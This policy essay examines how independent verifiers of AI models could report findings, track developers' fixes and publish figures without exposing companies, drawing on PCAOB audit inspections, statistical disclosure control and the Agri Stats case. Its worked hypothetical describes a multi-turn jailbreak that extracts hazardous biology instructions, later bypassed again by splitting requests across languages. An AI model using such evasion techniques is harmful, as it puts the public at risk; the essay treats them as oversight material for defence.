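The GAO could notice problems that can't be seen in any single contract. For example, every IVO in the country might earn most of its income from the same three developers. Each contract might comply with California's rule, yet every IVO would risk most of its income by offending those developers. The GAO could tell Congress this, but it could not cancel a licence or a contract. California's agency can act against an individual IVO, and must consider conflicts of interest when it writes its procedures for suspending one.

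The two approaches would work better together, and both lack a figure they need, which is each client's share of an IVO's income. If every IVO had to file these shares annually, California's agency could identify IVOs that depend heavily on particular clients, and the GAO could determine whether such dependence is common across the industry.

Such reports could miss an interest like that of Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813. In April 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee described Fathom as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO", the bill's term at the time for an IVO. Three consumer and children's groups that opposed the bill wrote that it wasn't clear whether anyone in the country except perhaps Fathom could meet the qualifications.

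Fathom doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the committee's remark. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a Fathom essay from later in 2025, describes Fathom as an independent non-profit policy organisation and says IVOs should be independent of both industry and government. It doesn't mention any plan for Fathom to become an IVO. It argues that market forces would favour safer companies because customers would value a demanding seal of approval.

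That could happen if customers can tell a demanding assessor from a lenient one. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat, but most of the market still produced false reports. A developer that mainly wants legal protection has even less reason to pay extra for a strict assessor.

It is not improper to ask the legislature to create a job and then want to do it, and Fathom may have useful expertise. But if Fathom becomes an IVO, California's law won't require its annual report to mention that it helped create the scheme, since that would not be a change.

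## Reporting whether developers fixed the problems found

An assessor that refuses a model, or approves it with conditions, normally tells the developer what to change. The Ohio General Assembly's bill would require anyone applying for an IVO licence to have a procedure for prescribing these changes and checking that the developer has made them. The bill doesn't set deadlines or a severity scale, so each IVO would choose its own.

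### The life of one finding

Suppose that on 3 March our assessor finds that one of developer A's models gives hazardous biology instructions when a user spreads the request over several innocent-looking messages. This works in 18 of 60 attempts. The assessor saves the conversations and records the exact version of the model and its settings, so that someone can later tell whether a fix worked.

The auditor rates the finding "critical", the highest of its three grades, because the harm could be severe and the trick takes no special skill. It should settle the rating before it hears developer A's objections, and record any later change.

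The assessor would do better to prescribe a result, such as that fewer than 1% of these attempts succeed, and let A decide how to achieve it. If the assessor told A to install a particular filter, it would later be judging its own design. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit American public companies, also leaves the method to the firm. Its staff paper *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) quotes the board's view that each firm "knows best how to manage its operations".

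A has 60 days, until 2 May. On 20 April it reports that it has installed a filter that checks whole conversations. The measure is still only "claimed complete", because the filter might run in A's own chatbot but not in the version that other businesses build into their products. Or A may have trained the model on the 60 saved conversations, so that it refuses those but still complies with slight variations.

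On 11 May the assessor tries 300 new requests of the same kind on every product that uses the model, and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the true success rate is probably below 1%, so the assessor closes the finding. The assessor's records should show that A met the deadline and that the check took three weeks. Otherwise the assessor's delay would make A look late.

In August, A releases a new version of the model. The filter had learned to recognise the old version's answers, so 12 of 300 requests now get through. The assessor reopens the finding and keeps the original date of 3 March. If it logged a new finding instead, the annual report would show one problem solved in ten weeks and another new one, even though A's customers had met the same weakness twice.

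An assessor can check that fixes still hold in a new version only if it knows about that version. Ohio's bill would have each applicant propose what developers must disclose, including risks that result from modifying a model after verification. A sensible rule would require developers to notify the assessor of every substantial change, and the assessor to then rerun its tests for each closed critical finding. This should take little work because the assessor already has the tests.

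### What evidence should close a finding

PCAOB staff apply five criteria when they judge whether an audit firm has fixed a problem. They carry over to AI fairly well.

**The PCAOB's criteria, applied to the invented finding**

| Criterion | What PCAOB staff ask | What would satisfy the AI assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Does the step differ from what the firm did before? | A new filter, as opposed to a reminder of existing policy |
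| Relevance | Does it address the criticism and its cause? | The filter reads whole conversations, which is where the trick works |
| Design | Does it suit the problem, and is it broad enough? | It covers every product that uses the model |
| Implementation | Did the firm put it into operation in time? | It was running by 2 May |
| Effectiveness | Did it work, or will it probably work? | No successes in 300 new attempts |

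An assessor could settle most of the first four from documents and interviews, but the last can only be settled by testing. The PCAOB is fairly flexible about that last one. Its staff may give credit for an unfinished remedy if the firm couldn't have completed it in time and has a plan with reasonable milestones. Strong efforts can also count in a firm's favour even when later inspections find the same kind of deficiency. This flexibility is reasonable for a change in how thousands of accountants work, but it would be too lenient for a safeguard that an assessor can test in a day.

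Some findings about AI developers resemble the PCAOB's, for example that employees don't report incidents. According to the staff paper, when a firm offers training as a remedy, the staff look at whether it is mandatory, whether it reaches the people whose work was deficient, and how it differs from earlier training. If a firm leaves a new tool to its auditors' discretion and few of them adopt it, the staff may not accept it as a fix. Likewise, an AI developer that offers business customers an optional filter should expect that it may not be accepted as a fix if few of them use it.

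The PCAOB also expects more when a problem comes back. A criticism that appears in two consecutive reports counts as a repeat, even if inspectors filed it under different headings, and training alone may no longer be enough. Suppose A repairs its filter and users get past it by splitting the request between two languages. The assessor should probably treat this as the same problem, because A has twice blocked one version of a trick without fixing the underlying weakness. DeFond and Lennox, in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, raise a similar concern about auditors. Inspectors don't choose audits at random, so their findings may not be typical of a firm's work, and a firm that sees a finding as a one-off has less reason to change its general procedures.

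### Why one compliance rate isn't enough

By the end of the year, the assessor had confirmed that 28 of its 40 remedial measures were complete. Developers said they had completed another six, but the assessor hadn't checked these. Four weren't due yet and two were overdue.

Dividing 28 by 40 gives a compliance rate of 70%, but that counts measures that aren't due yet against developers. The assessor had confirmed 28 of the 36 measures that were due, or 78%. If all six claims also held up, the rate would be 94% (34 of 36), so the two figures are best read as a range. The assessor could narrow that range using its record of how often claims fail. If one claim in five had failed its first check that year, about five of the six would probably pass, for a rate of around 92%.

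All these rates count a missing signature the same as a model that helps with biological weapons. An assessor could even raise its clients' rate by prescribing trivial changes. Adding 20 such changes, all confirmed, would raise the 78% to 86%. I therefore want every annual report to include at least the following table.

**Invented figures: remedial measures at the end of the year**

| Severity | Prescribed | Confirmed | Claimed, unchecked | Not yet due | Overdue | Oldest still open | Reopened |
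|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 303 days | 1 |
| Serious | 13 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 210 days | 0 |
| Minor | 22 | 18 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 95 days | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 28 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 303 days | 1 |

The assessor had confirmed 18 of the 20 minor measures that were due (90%) but only 2 of the 5 critical ones. A legislator who saw only the 78% would have no reason to suspect this.

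*Severity* is useful only if the report defines the grades. *Prescribed* gives the starting total for each row, so readers can calculate their own rates.

*Confirmed* should cover only fixes that the assessor has checked itself. *Claimed, unchecked* often reveals more about the assessor than about its clients, since a growing backlog suggests that the assessor has too few staff. *Not yet due* keeps recent measures from lowering the rate, but it can also reveal generous deadlines. A critical measure that stayed in this category for most of a year would need an explanation.

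*Overdue* should count from the first deadline. Otherwise, an assessor could empty the column by granting extensions. *Oldest still open* also guards against this, because it counts from the day the assessor reported the problem, regardless of extensions. The 303 days in the critical row belong to A's biology finding, which A failed to fix again by its new deadline. *Reopened* shows how many fixes didn't last.

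The next report should begin with the 12 measures that remain open. If it covered only new measures, the two overdue ones would drop out of the reports even though nobody had completed them.

### Ohio's wording and Virginia's

Ohio's bill would require the report to include the remedial measures themselves and "whether the developer or deployer complied with those measures". This seems to mean a list with an answer for each measure. Virginia's original bill would have required only "aggregated and anonymized compliance with prescribed remediation", which a single figure, such as 78% compliance, might satisfy.

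From an Ohio report, a legislator could learn that A's model gave out hazardous biology instructions, that the assessor ordered a fix, and that A was late. A reader of a Virginia report would not learn what was wrong or who was responsible. Neither would the licensing agency, since the IVO would send it the same combined figure. The agency might find out by auditing the IVO, which in Virginia would have to keep its records of corrective action for ten years. Ohio's bill would apply the ten-year requirement only to the documents behind an IVO's annual report.

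The Ohio version would also let readers check the assessor. An IVO must revoke its verification of a model if the developer fails to carry out a corrective action. If a model is on the IVO's list of verified products but has a critical corrective action still outstanding after ten months, the attorney general can ask why the verification still stands. Virginia's bill had the same revocation rule and product list, but its compliance figures were anonymous, so nobody could match them to the listed products.

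People injured by an AI system would particularly want to know whether the developer fixed the problems found. In Ohio, a claimant could overcome the developer's legal protection on grounds that include the developer's failure to implement a prescribed fix, if that failure helped cause the injury.

Ohio's wording still has weaknesses. "Complied" suggests a yes or no, which leaves no obvious place for the six unchecked claims. The bill doesn't expressly require the developer's name beside each measure, and an IVO may redact some of the details. The IVO also has an incentive to grant a client more time instead of admitting that the client has failed to comply, because admitting it means revoking the verification and perhaps losing the client. The attorney general could deal with much of this by requiring the table above as well as the list.

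### How the PCAOB divides its reports

The PCAOB, a non-profit corporation that Congress created to oversee the audits of public companies, has spent two decades deciding which of its findings to make public. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), it inspects audit firms with at least 100 public-company clients every year and the rest at least once every three years. By law it must publish a report on each inspection, and it issues more than 150 a year.

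Part I of a PCAOB inspection report is public from the start. Part I.A covers audits in which the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB's description of its inspection procedures explains that Part I.B covers other departures from the standards and Part I.C covers apparent breaches of the independence rules.

Part I names the audit firm but not the companies whose audits were deficient. McKenna, Pevzner and colleagues attribute this, in *Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss*, to the risk of lawsuits and to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that created the board. A board member's speech, *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, describes it as a choice the board made early on. An investor can't tell from the report whether a particular company had a deficient audit. But the PCAOB does name the party that has to fix the problem, whereas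 Virginia's bill would have concealed that party's identity.

Part II contains criticisms of the firm's quality control, meaning the training, supervision and other systems that are supposed to prevent bad audits. The law keeps these private at first. What happens next takes several steps:

1. The firm has 12 months from the date of the report to show the PCAOB's staff that it has dealt with each criticism.
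2. The staff evaluate the evidence and make a recommendation to the board.
3. The board decides whether the firm has satisfied it on each point.
4. If the answer is no, the firm has 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, for a review.
5. Unless the SEC overturns the decision, the board publishes the criticism.

A firm that fixes the problems can thus keep a criticism out of public view permanently. If it doesn't, the PCAOB also names it on its *Remediation* page, which lists firms that failed to satisfy the board. Publication carries a financial risk too. The University of Kansas' *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020) describes research by Nathan Lundstrom, a former auditor, on how published findings increase firms' exposure to lawsuits.

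The board can accept reasonable progress, so a firm whose criticisms remain unpublished after 12 months may not have solved its problems. Publication also isn't a verdict on the whole firm. When the board published criticisms of Deloitte in 2011, its *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* explained that the board judges only whether the firm made enough effort and progress on those particular criticisms in the time allowed.

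### What happened when the criticisms came out

Researchers disagree about how much publication harms audit firms. McKenna and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Nagy as evidence that the release of Part II damages a firm's reputation, and the consequences they list include losing clients and having difficulty attracting new ones. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* (Udeh, 2017) examined 158 reports published between 2004 and 2012. Among the smaller firms, which the PCAOB inspects every three years, the number of published deficiencies affected whether a firm gave up its registration with the board. Most separations between firms and clients happened within the first year.

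Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich (2018) re-examined the earlier evidence in *Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information*. After accounting for the trend in each firm's market share over the previous year, they found no sign that clients reacted to the release of Part II. Clients had apparently reacted already, since firms criticized for their audit work lost market share after Part I came out, and firms criticized for their management lost it between the end of the 12 months allowed for fixes and Part II's publication.

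This is evidence against the simple view that publication informs the market, which then punishes the firm. The threat of publication may still be useful, because a firm may work hard to avoid it regardless of what clients already know. Johnson, Reichelt and Soileau (2018), in *No news is bad news*, studied the largest firms from 2007 to 2015, measuring changes from the earliest date on which Part II could have appeared. The firms' fees eventually fell after that date, while the quality of their clients' financial reporting improved. Fees rose again three years after the actual release, so the damage to reputation may have been temporary.

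Whether firms fix the problems seems to matter. Aobdia, in *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firms’ Quality Control System Deficiencies*, used the PCAOB's own data, including data on deficiencies, and found evidence that failing to fix them lowers audit quality.

Pressure for a clean record can also lead to cheating. In 2014 the PCAOB found deficiencies in 54% of the KPMG audits it inspected. KPMG responded partly by rewarding teams for clean inspections. McKenna and colleagues recount that from 2015 to 2017 KPMG obtained the PCAOB's confidential lists of audits due for inspection, which let teams alter their working papers in advance. An AI assessor should avoid telling a developer which fixes it will recheck or what requests it will use to test them.

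The main objection to the 12-month rule is that the public learns late. The 12 months start on the report's date, which may be long after inspectors saw the problem. Johnson and colleagues note that delays pushed publication one to four years past the expected date. In the meantime, clients with good contacts may know about the problem while ordinary investors do not. Buslepp and colleagues also worry about this imbalance. If a firm fixes the problem within the 12 months, the public never learns about it.

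### The PCAOB in 2026

In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that proposal. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. The PCAOB still applies the 12-month rule. It expanded one old report in March because a firm hadn't dealt with criticisms in time (PCAOB 2026), and it expanded two more on 1 September.

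Inspection results have improved sharply. At the four largest firms, the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency was 26% in both the 2022 and 2023 inspections, then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young, it fell from 37% to 5% in two years. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that an October staff report found continued improvement across a broad range of firms.

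The CLS Blue Sky Blog post argues that the latest fall is too large for chance and doubts that better audits explain all of it. Firms have 30 days to challenge a draft report before the board, and can then take the challenge to the SEC. Both procedures are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the firms improved or the regulator removed findings that its staff had proposed. The post admits that it is speculating. The October staff report can't settle which explanation is right, because it comes from the regulator whose findings are in doubt.

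Our assessor's table could raise the same suspicion. If the table listed five critical measures this year and one the next, the assessor's clients might have become safer, or they might have persuaded the assessor to call four problems "serious" instead. It would help to add a line under the table with the number of findings the assessor dropped or downgraded after a developer objected.

A planned change to the PCAOB's inspections could make its reports less informative. Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, reported in June that the chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wanted to revamp the inspections. The plan is to examine a firm's whole system of quality control instead of deficiencies in particular audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. There are good reasons to look for the causes of deficiencies, but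 criticisms of quality control go in Part II, so more of the board's findings would start out secret unless it also changes what it publishes.

### A 12-month rule for AI

An AI regulator could use the same threat of publication with less secrecy. It could publish the severity table every year, so that the public knew how many serious problems there were before they were fixed, and withhold the developer's name and the description while the developer worked on a fix. If the developer missed its deadline, the regulator would publish both.

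Twelve months would be far too long for most safeguards, because the developer might have replaced the model by then. Sixty days seems more reasonable for a filter, with up to a year for changes to management or staffing.

Publishing a detailed account of A's unfixed biology problem would also help attackers, a risk the PCAOB rarely faces. The notice should therefore name A, the model, the type of harm and the missed deadline, but leave out the method until A has fixed the problem.

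The regulator should decide whether to publish, as the PCAOB's board does after hearing from its staff. An assessor that depended on A for nearly half its income would find it too easy to grant another extension.

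## When combined figures still identify a company

Suppose our hypothetical assessor reports that 10 of its 40 remedial measures concerned cybersecurity, without naming the developers who received them. Nine went to developer A and one to developer D. D can subtract its own measure from the total and learn that its competitors received nine. If D also knows that A was the only other developer with cybersecurity problems, it can work out that A received all nine.

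Disclosure control refers to statistical methods for publishing totals without revealing individual contributors' figures. A city's census total protects each household well because one household barely changes it. A total for five developers protects each company much less, because one company can account for most of it and each of the other four already knows its own share. Those four also have the most to gain from working out the rest.

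### Three attacks on the worked example

D can also apply the subtraction it used on the cybersecurity measures to refusals. The assessor refused two models, and D knows that one was its own, so the assessor refused one other model. D can't work out whose it was from the total alone, but it might be able to from other parts of the report.

A reader can also work out one company's figure by comparing two reports. Suppose the state's only other assessor has a single client, developer F. Our assessor publishes a total of 40 remedial measures, and the attorney general publishes a statewide total of 46. The other six must belong to F, although neither report names F.

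Comparing successive years' reports can also reveal one company's figure. If next year's report corrects this year's total number of measures from 40 to 43, and explains that one developer's assessment finished too late to count, readers can tell that the developer received three measures. American guidance for statistical agencies, *Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (1994), similarly requires an agency that withholds the figure for either of two years to withhold the change between them, since anyone who knew the change and one year's figure could calculate the other.

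The most damaging attack on the worked example matches the totals with public facts, including the list of verified models that the Ohio General Assembly's bill requires. Suppose D told its customers in the spring that it had submitted two models, and only one is on the list. The assessor examined 12 models and approved nine. Of the other three, it refused two and one was withdrawn. From those figures alone, an outsider would estimate a two-in-three chance that D's missing model was refused. A can be certain that it was, because A knows the withdrawn model was its own.

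Giving only an approximate number of refusals wouldn't hide D's failure to gain approval, since the list would still be exact. The list also has to stay, because people injured by a product need to know whether it was verified. The assessor could merge refusals and withdrawals into a single public category, "not approved", with a count of three. That would hide whether D had been refused or had withdrawn, but it would also hide whether the assessor had ever refused a model, which is one of the most useful facts in the report. The assessor would do better to keep the categories separate and warn developers, before they apply, that people may notice a missing name.

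### How meat companies put names to anonymous figures

Agri Stats collects figures on costs, output and prices from competing American meat processors, checks them, and sends the processors reports that compare the figures. Many of these reports identified plants only by a line number. The Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026) reproduces a lawsuit in which the US government and six states alleged that processors routinely worked out the names.

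At Tyson, employees from several departments took part in what the company called the "naming process" for pork plants. An employee of the processor Mountaire considered this work part of her official duties. A Butterball employee boasted, "I can pick the companies for rankings with 100% certainty." Agri Stats had made this easier by listing the participating plants at the front of each report, and at least one customer threatened to cancel some reports if it removed the list.

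Tyson's director of competitive intelligence testified that once he had identified a plant in one Agri Stats report, he could identify it in others by searching for the same number. He could do this because Agri Stats often gave figures to four decimal places.

Our assessor could make a similar mistake with its income. Suppose it publishes each client's share without names, and one row shows 33% of assessment fees and 47% of all income. The assessor charges the same fee for every model, so 33% of fees means four of the 12 models. Anyone who knows that A submitted four models can identify the row as A's and infer that A also bought something other than assessments. Publishing the two columns separately, each sorted by size and rounded to the nearest 10%, would make this harder, though the largest client would probably still top both.

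The parties settled the Agri Stats case before trial, so no court has ruled on the allegations. The meat processors also had more data and a stronger motive than AI developers would have. They received hundreds of pages at a time, sometimes weekly, and could use the information to raise prices. The government's economist estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7% after pork processors stopped taking part. A rival's count of remedial measures is much less useful than its prices, though its test scores for an unreleased model might be very useful.

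The Federal Register notice also explains that shared information is riskier for competition when a trusted third party has audited it. This is a problem for AI assessors, because trusted auditing also makes their figures useful to the public. But Agri Stats refused to sell its reports to the shops and restaurants that bought the meat, whereas an annual report on a public website would inform a developer's customers as well as its rivals.

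### The p% rule

An assessor must decide which totals are safe to publish. The chapter *Magnitude tabular data* in the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*, a European guide by Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025), recommends a test for this called the *p*% rule.

Call the total *T*, the largest contribution *x*₁ and the second largest *x*₂. The contributor best placed to estimate *x*₁ is the one with the second-largest figure, because it can subtract more than anyone else. Its estimate is *T* − *x*₂, which is too high by *T* − *x*₁ − *x*₂. The total is unsafe if that error is less than *p*% of the largest contribution:

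*T* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁

Suppose our assessor sets *p* at 15. For all remedial measures, *T* is 40, A's figure is 18 and B's is 9. The remainder is 40 − 18 − 9 = 13, far above the 2.7 that is 15% of A's figure. B could work out only that A received at most 31 measures, so the assessor can publish the total.

For the cybersecurity measures, the remainder is 10 − 9 − 1 = 0. D's estimate of A's figure would be exact, so the assessor should withhold the total. The total of two refusals also fails the rule, since 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. To publish it anyway, the assessor would have to decide that the public's interest in refusals outweighs the rule.

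Withholding one figure is often not enough. Suppose a report withholds the number of measures for cybersecurity but gives 40 in total, 17 for biology and 13 for all other areas. Any reader can calculate that the missing figure is 10. The assessor would have to withhold another figure, such as the one for biology, so that readers could calculate only that biology and cybersecurity had a combined total of 27. Statistical offices call this secondary suppression. In a small table, it can remove much of the information readers wanted.

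The rule also rests on assumptions about what competitors know. Suppose B can guess, to within 20%, how many measures C, D and E received between them. The true number is 13, so B's guess, and therefore its estimate of A's figure, would be off by at most 2.6. That is below the 2.7 that the assessor considers safe. The total of 40 passes the basic rule but fails once the assessor allows for this knowledge. Such guesses are plausible in an industry with five companies whose staff move between them.

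Several companies could also pool their figures. B, C and D received 19 measures between them, so together they could estimate A's figure at 21, which is about 17% too high and only just passes the test. *Magnitude tabular data* describes such coalitions as fairly unlikely but gives the more realistic example of a financial adviser who works for several of the companies. A security firm that tests models for three of our five developers would be in a similar position.

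The chapter says that agencies must keep *p* secret. If B knew that the assessor had set *p* at 15, it would know that 31 was at least 15% above A's true figure, and could lower its upper limit for A from 31 to 26. An annual report that describes the assessor's methods should therefore say that the assessor applied a concentration rule, but the assessor should give the value of *p* only to the regulator.

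Applying the rule strictly to five developers could empty many of the report's more detailed tables. The assessor could avoid this by asking the companies for permission. Both A and D would have to agree before the assessor published the cybersecurity total, because A could use it to work out D's figure too.

In European foreign trade statistics, statistical offices protect only companies that ask for it and account for more than a certain share of a figure, because standard rules would have hidden a very large part of the tables. Ohio's attorney general could adopt the same default for AI. The assessor would publish a total unless a developer with a large share of it objected, which would at least avoid hiding figures that nobody minded sharing. This default shouldn't apply to refusals, since the developers concerned would usually object.

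### The antitrust guideline and its withdrawal

Antitrust law adds a separate concern, which is that competitors may compete less once they can see one another's figures. For many years American companies had a simple guideline to follow. The Justice Department and FTC's *Statement of Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission Enforcement Policy* described a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and wages in health care. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the two agencies would not challenge a survey that met these conditions:

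- a third party managed it;
- the data were more than three months old;
- at least five providers contributed to each published figure;
- no provider accounted for more than 25% of any figure;
- nobody could identify a particular provider's prices or pay from the results.

Our assessor's total of 40 would not have qualified, because A accounts for 45% of it. Few totals from five AI developers would qualify, because the average share among five contributors is 20%, and a company only slightly larger than the others would exceed the limit. A survey outside the zone wasn't automatically illegal, but the agencies would weigh its benefits against its effect on competition.

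The guideline covered health care, but Winston & Strawn's *No More Antitrust “Safety Zones” (Part II)* (2023) notes that companies in other industries also treated it as strong guidance. The Justice Department withdrew it in February 2023, calling it and two related statements "overly permissive on certain subjects, such as information sharing". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for antitrust enforcement, did the same in July.

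Nothing had clearly taken its place by the spring of 2026. In February the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public what new guidance on cooperation between competitors should cover, and listed data sharing as a possible topic. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the agencies later extended the comment deadline to 21 May, and early responses disagreed about what the guidance should do.

The Agri Stats settlement suggests what the government now accepts. Most figures that cover at least half of a meat market would need data from at least three processors, with none accounting for more than 70%. New categories in a subsidiary's price reports would need at least five processors, with none accounting for more than 50%. Agri Stats would no longer be allowed to publish lists of participants or rank them. When the government published the settlement in June 2026, a federal court still had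 to approve it.

**The rules applied to two of the assessor's totals**

| Rule | All 40 measures (five developers, largest share 45%) | 10 cybersecurity measures (two developers, largest share 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| *p*% rule with *p* = 15 | Passes | Fails |
| Former guideline: five contributors, none above 25% | Fails | Fails |
| Agri Stats, most figures: three contributors, none above 70% | Passes | Fails |
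| Agri Stats, new price categories: five contributors, none above 50% | Passes | Fails |

The settlement would bind only Agri Stats. Limits on market share can also allow a disclosure that the *p*% rule would block. Suppose three developers received 20, 19 and 1 measures, and the report published the total of 40. The largest share is 50%, which the three-contributor rule allows. But the developer with 19 could subtract its own figure from the total and estimate its larger rival's at 21, which is only one too high.

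The settlement's ban on lists of participants would also conflict with the lists of verified products in Ohio's bill and the Virginia General Assembly's original bill. In announcing the settlement, the Justice Department called it a red flag when companies share with their closest competitors information they consider too sensitive for the wider market. A published list avoids that problem because everyone can read it.

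### Adding random noise

Under differential privacy, the assessor protects contributors by adding a random number to the true total and publishing the result. The method guarantees mathematically that adding or removing any one developer's whole contribution changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where *e* is about 2.72 and the assessor chooses ε (epsilon). A smaller ε gives more protection. At ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with A's measures in the total as without them.

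A standard method is to draw the random number from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away evenly on both sides. Its standard deviation is √2 × *b*, where *b* is the scale. If one developer can contribute up to 18 measures, the guarantee requires *b* = 18/ε. At ε = 1, *b* is 18 and the standard deviation is about 25.

That is far too much noise for a total of 40. The published figure would be off by more than 10 about 57% of the time and below zero about 5% of the time. A legislator might read that the assessor had prescribed 15 measures, or 65, when it had prescribed 40.

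The assessor would also have to fix the limit of 18 before it saw the year's results. If it instead set the limit to the largest figure in those results and then published the amount of noise, readers could work out A's exact count.

The auditor could add less noise by protecting a single measure instead of a whole developer. The standard deviation would be only about 1.4, so the total would be almost exact. But this would hide only whether developer A received 17 measures or 18, and A is more likely to worry that readers will learn it received far more than anyone else.

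Every extra figure weakens the guarantee. If the report includes ten noisy totals, each at ε = 1, the combined ε can reach 10, and the factor of 2.7 can rise to about 22,000. To keep the overall ε at 1, the assessor could give each total an ε of 0.1, but this would require ten times as much noise in each.

The method works much better with many contributors. If 500 businesses had received 4,000 measures, still with a limit of 18 each, the same noise would typically change the total by less than 1%. Ohio's scheme, which would include deployers, could eventually have enough clients for this. Differential privacy would then have a major advantage over the *p*% rule, because its guarantee holds however much the reader already knows and however many companies pool their figures. It would still not protect D from the list of verified products, which has to be exact to be useful.

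### Bands, delay, longer periods and pooling

With only a few developers, simpler methods are likely to work better. The easiest is to publish a range. If the assessor reported that between 5 and 20 measures concerned cybersecurity, D would know only that the other developers had received between 4 and 19. Legislators would lose little, since they would hardly act differently on 10 measures than on 12. Ranges are less suitable for very small counts, because "between zero and three refusals" would hide whether the assessor refuses anyone. A range for refusals should therefore start at one whenever there has been at least one. The assessor should also set its ranges in advance and keep them from year to year, because readers could narrow down the true figure if the ranges were redrawn each time.

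Delaying publication can make the information less useful, but it doesn't stop anyone from identifying a company. The Agri Stats settlement would require data to be at least 45 days old on average, and at least 90 days old if they reflect decisions about production. An annual report filed in mid-April on the previous calendar year would meet both limits. But the government warns in its explanation of the settlement that even figures several months old can be current if the contracts they describe last a year. Similarly, a weakness in a model matters as long as customers use the model, and a refusal may embarrass a developer even longer. Delay is therefore most useful for test results on models that their developers have since replaced.

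A total over several years can include more contributors than a single year's. Suppose that over three years A received 19 cybersecurity measures, B received 8, C received 6 and D received 3, for a total of 36. The remainder is 36 − 19 − 8 = 9, well above 15% of 19, so the assessor could publish the three-year total even though it had to withhold the first year's. The remainder is large enough because B and C had problems in later years. If A and D had been the only recipients every year, it would still be zero.

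The three-year periods shouldn't overlap. If the assessor published a new three-year total every year, the difference between one total and the next would be the newest year's figure minus the figure for the year that dropped out. Anyone who knew one of those figures could calculate the other. Separate periods avoid this problem, but legislators would have to wait up to three years to see whether things had improved, which is probably too long for cybersecurity.

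A regulator that received every IVO's report on a common form could also pool the figures. If three IVOs had five clients each, with no overlap, a total could cover 15 companies. The regulator would first need to combine entries for any developer that used more than one IVO, and for companies with the same owner. Otherwise a total could seem to have four contributors when two of them were the same developer or had the same owner.

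Pooling works only if the assessors don't publish the same figures separately, as the attack on F showed. The regulator would have to choose between one well-protected total for the state and a separate total for each assessor, which is riskier but lets readers compare them. It could publish approvals and refusals by assessor, because legislators need those to spot a lenient assessor, and pool the more sensitive breakdowns by type of risk.

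If only five developers train the most capable models, a total for those models covers at most five companies, however many assessors supply the figures. The regulator could enlarge the group by adding businesses that merely use AI, but legislators would learn little about either kind of system from a total that combined a leading model with a hundred AI shopping assistants.

### Calculating a total without sharing the figures

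Secure joint computation lets several parties calculate a total without showing their figures to one another or to anyone else. In a simple version, each company splits its figure into random pieces that add up to it. With three companies, A could split its 9 into 31, −50 and 28, keep one piece and send one to each of the others. D and another company do the same with their figures. Each company then adds up the pieces it holds and announces the result, and the three results add up to the total. Nobody can work out A's 9 from a single piece. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which the pieces reveal nothing at all about the size of the original number.)

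The method hides the inputs from everyone involved, but it can't hide what the output implies. If the total is 10, D can still subtract its own 1 and learn that the others had 9 between them. Cryptographers allow for this by guaranteeing only that nobody learns more than they could work out from the total and their own figure, which is often a lot when there are so few developers.

Our single assessor also wouldn't need the method, because it prescribed the measures itself and so already holds all five developers' figures. The method would be more useful to several assessors who wanted a pooled total but whose contracts barred them from showing their clients' figures to one another or to a government office.

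They could build the *p*% rule into the calculation so that it produced a total only if the total was safe to publish. It would produce no figure for the cybersecurity measures, and a regulator who needed one would have to get it from the assessor in confidence.

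## Trade secrets, redactions and who can check them

Our hypothetical assessor can't report every finding as a total. Its account of how users got hazardous biology instructions out of developer A's model is text, so someone has to decide which parts to publish. The usual reason given for redactions is "trade secret," but companies tend to use the term more loosely than the law does.

### What counts as a trade secret

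The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects business, scientific and technical information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means, such as studying a product they have bought. Almost every state has a similar test. California's leaves out the words about readily finding it out, which slightly favours owners.

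Under the European Union's 2016 directive, information must pass three tests to be a trade secret. It must not be generally known or easily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. According to the directive's preamble, information has commercial value if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's business interests or ability to compete. This is broader than the American test, which depends on what other people could gain from the information. However, the directive does not override laws that require companies to disclose information in the public interest.

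**The tests applied to five kinds of information**

| Information | Trade secret? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a model | Usually, if the developer hasn't released the model's weights | It helps rivals estimate costs |
| Training method | Usually, if it is specific | Rivals could copy it |
| Benchmark score | Rarely for a public product, probably for an unreleased model | Customers can test a public product themselves |
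| Unfixed flaw | Doubtful | It is mainly useful to attackers, and any user might discover it |
| The fact that a model failed | Probably not | It helps nobody build a better product |

A developer can have a stronger claim to secrecy for one of a model's scores than for another. Our assessor's most dangerous model scores 12 on the biology test with its safeguards on and 78 without them. Any customer could measure the 12, but measuring the 78 takes a version without safeguards or a lot of skill in breaking them, so the developer has a much better claim to keep the 78 secret.

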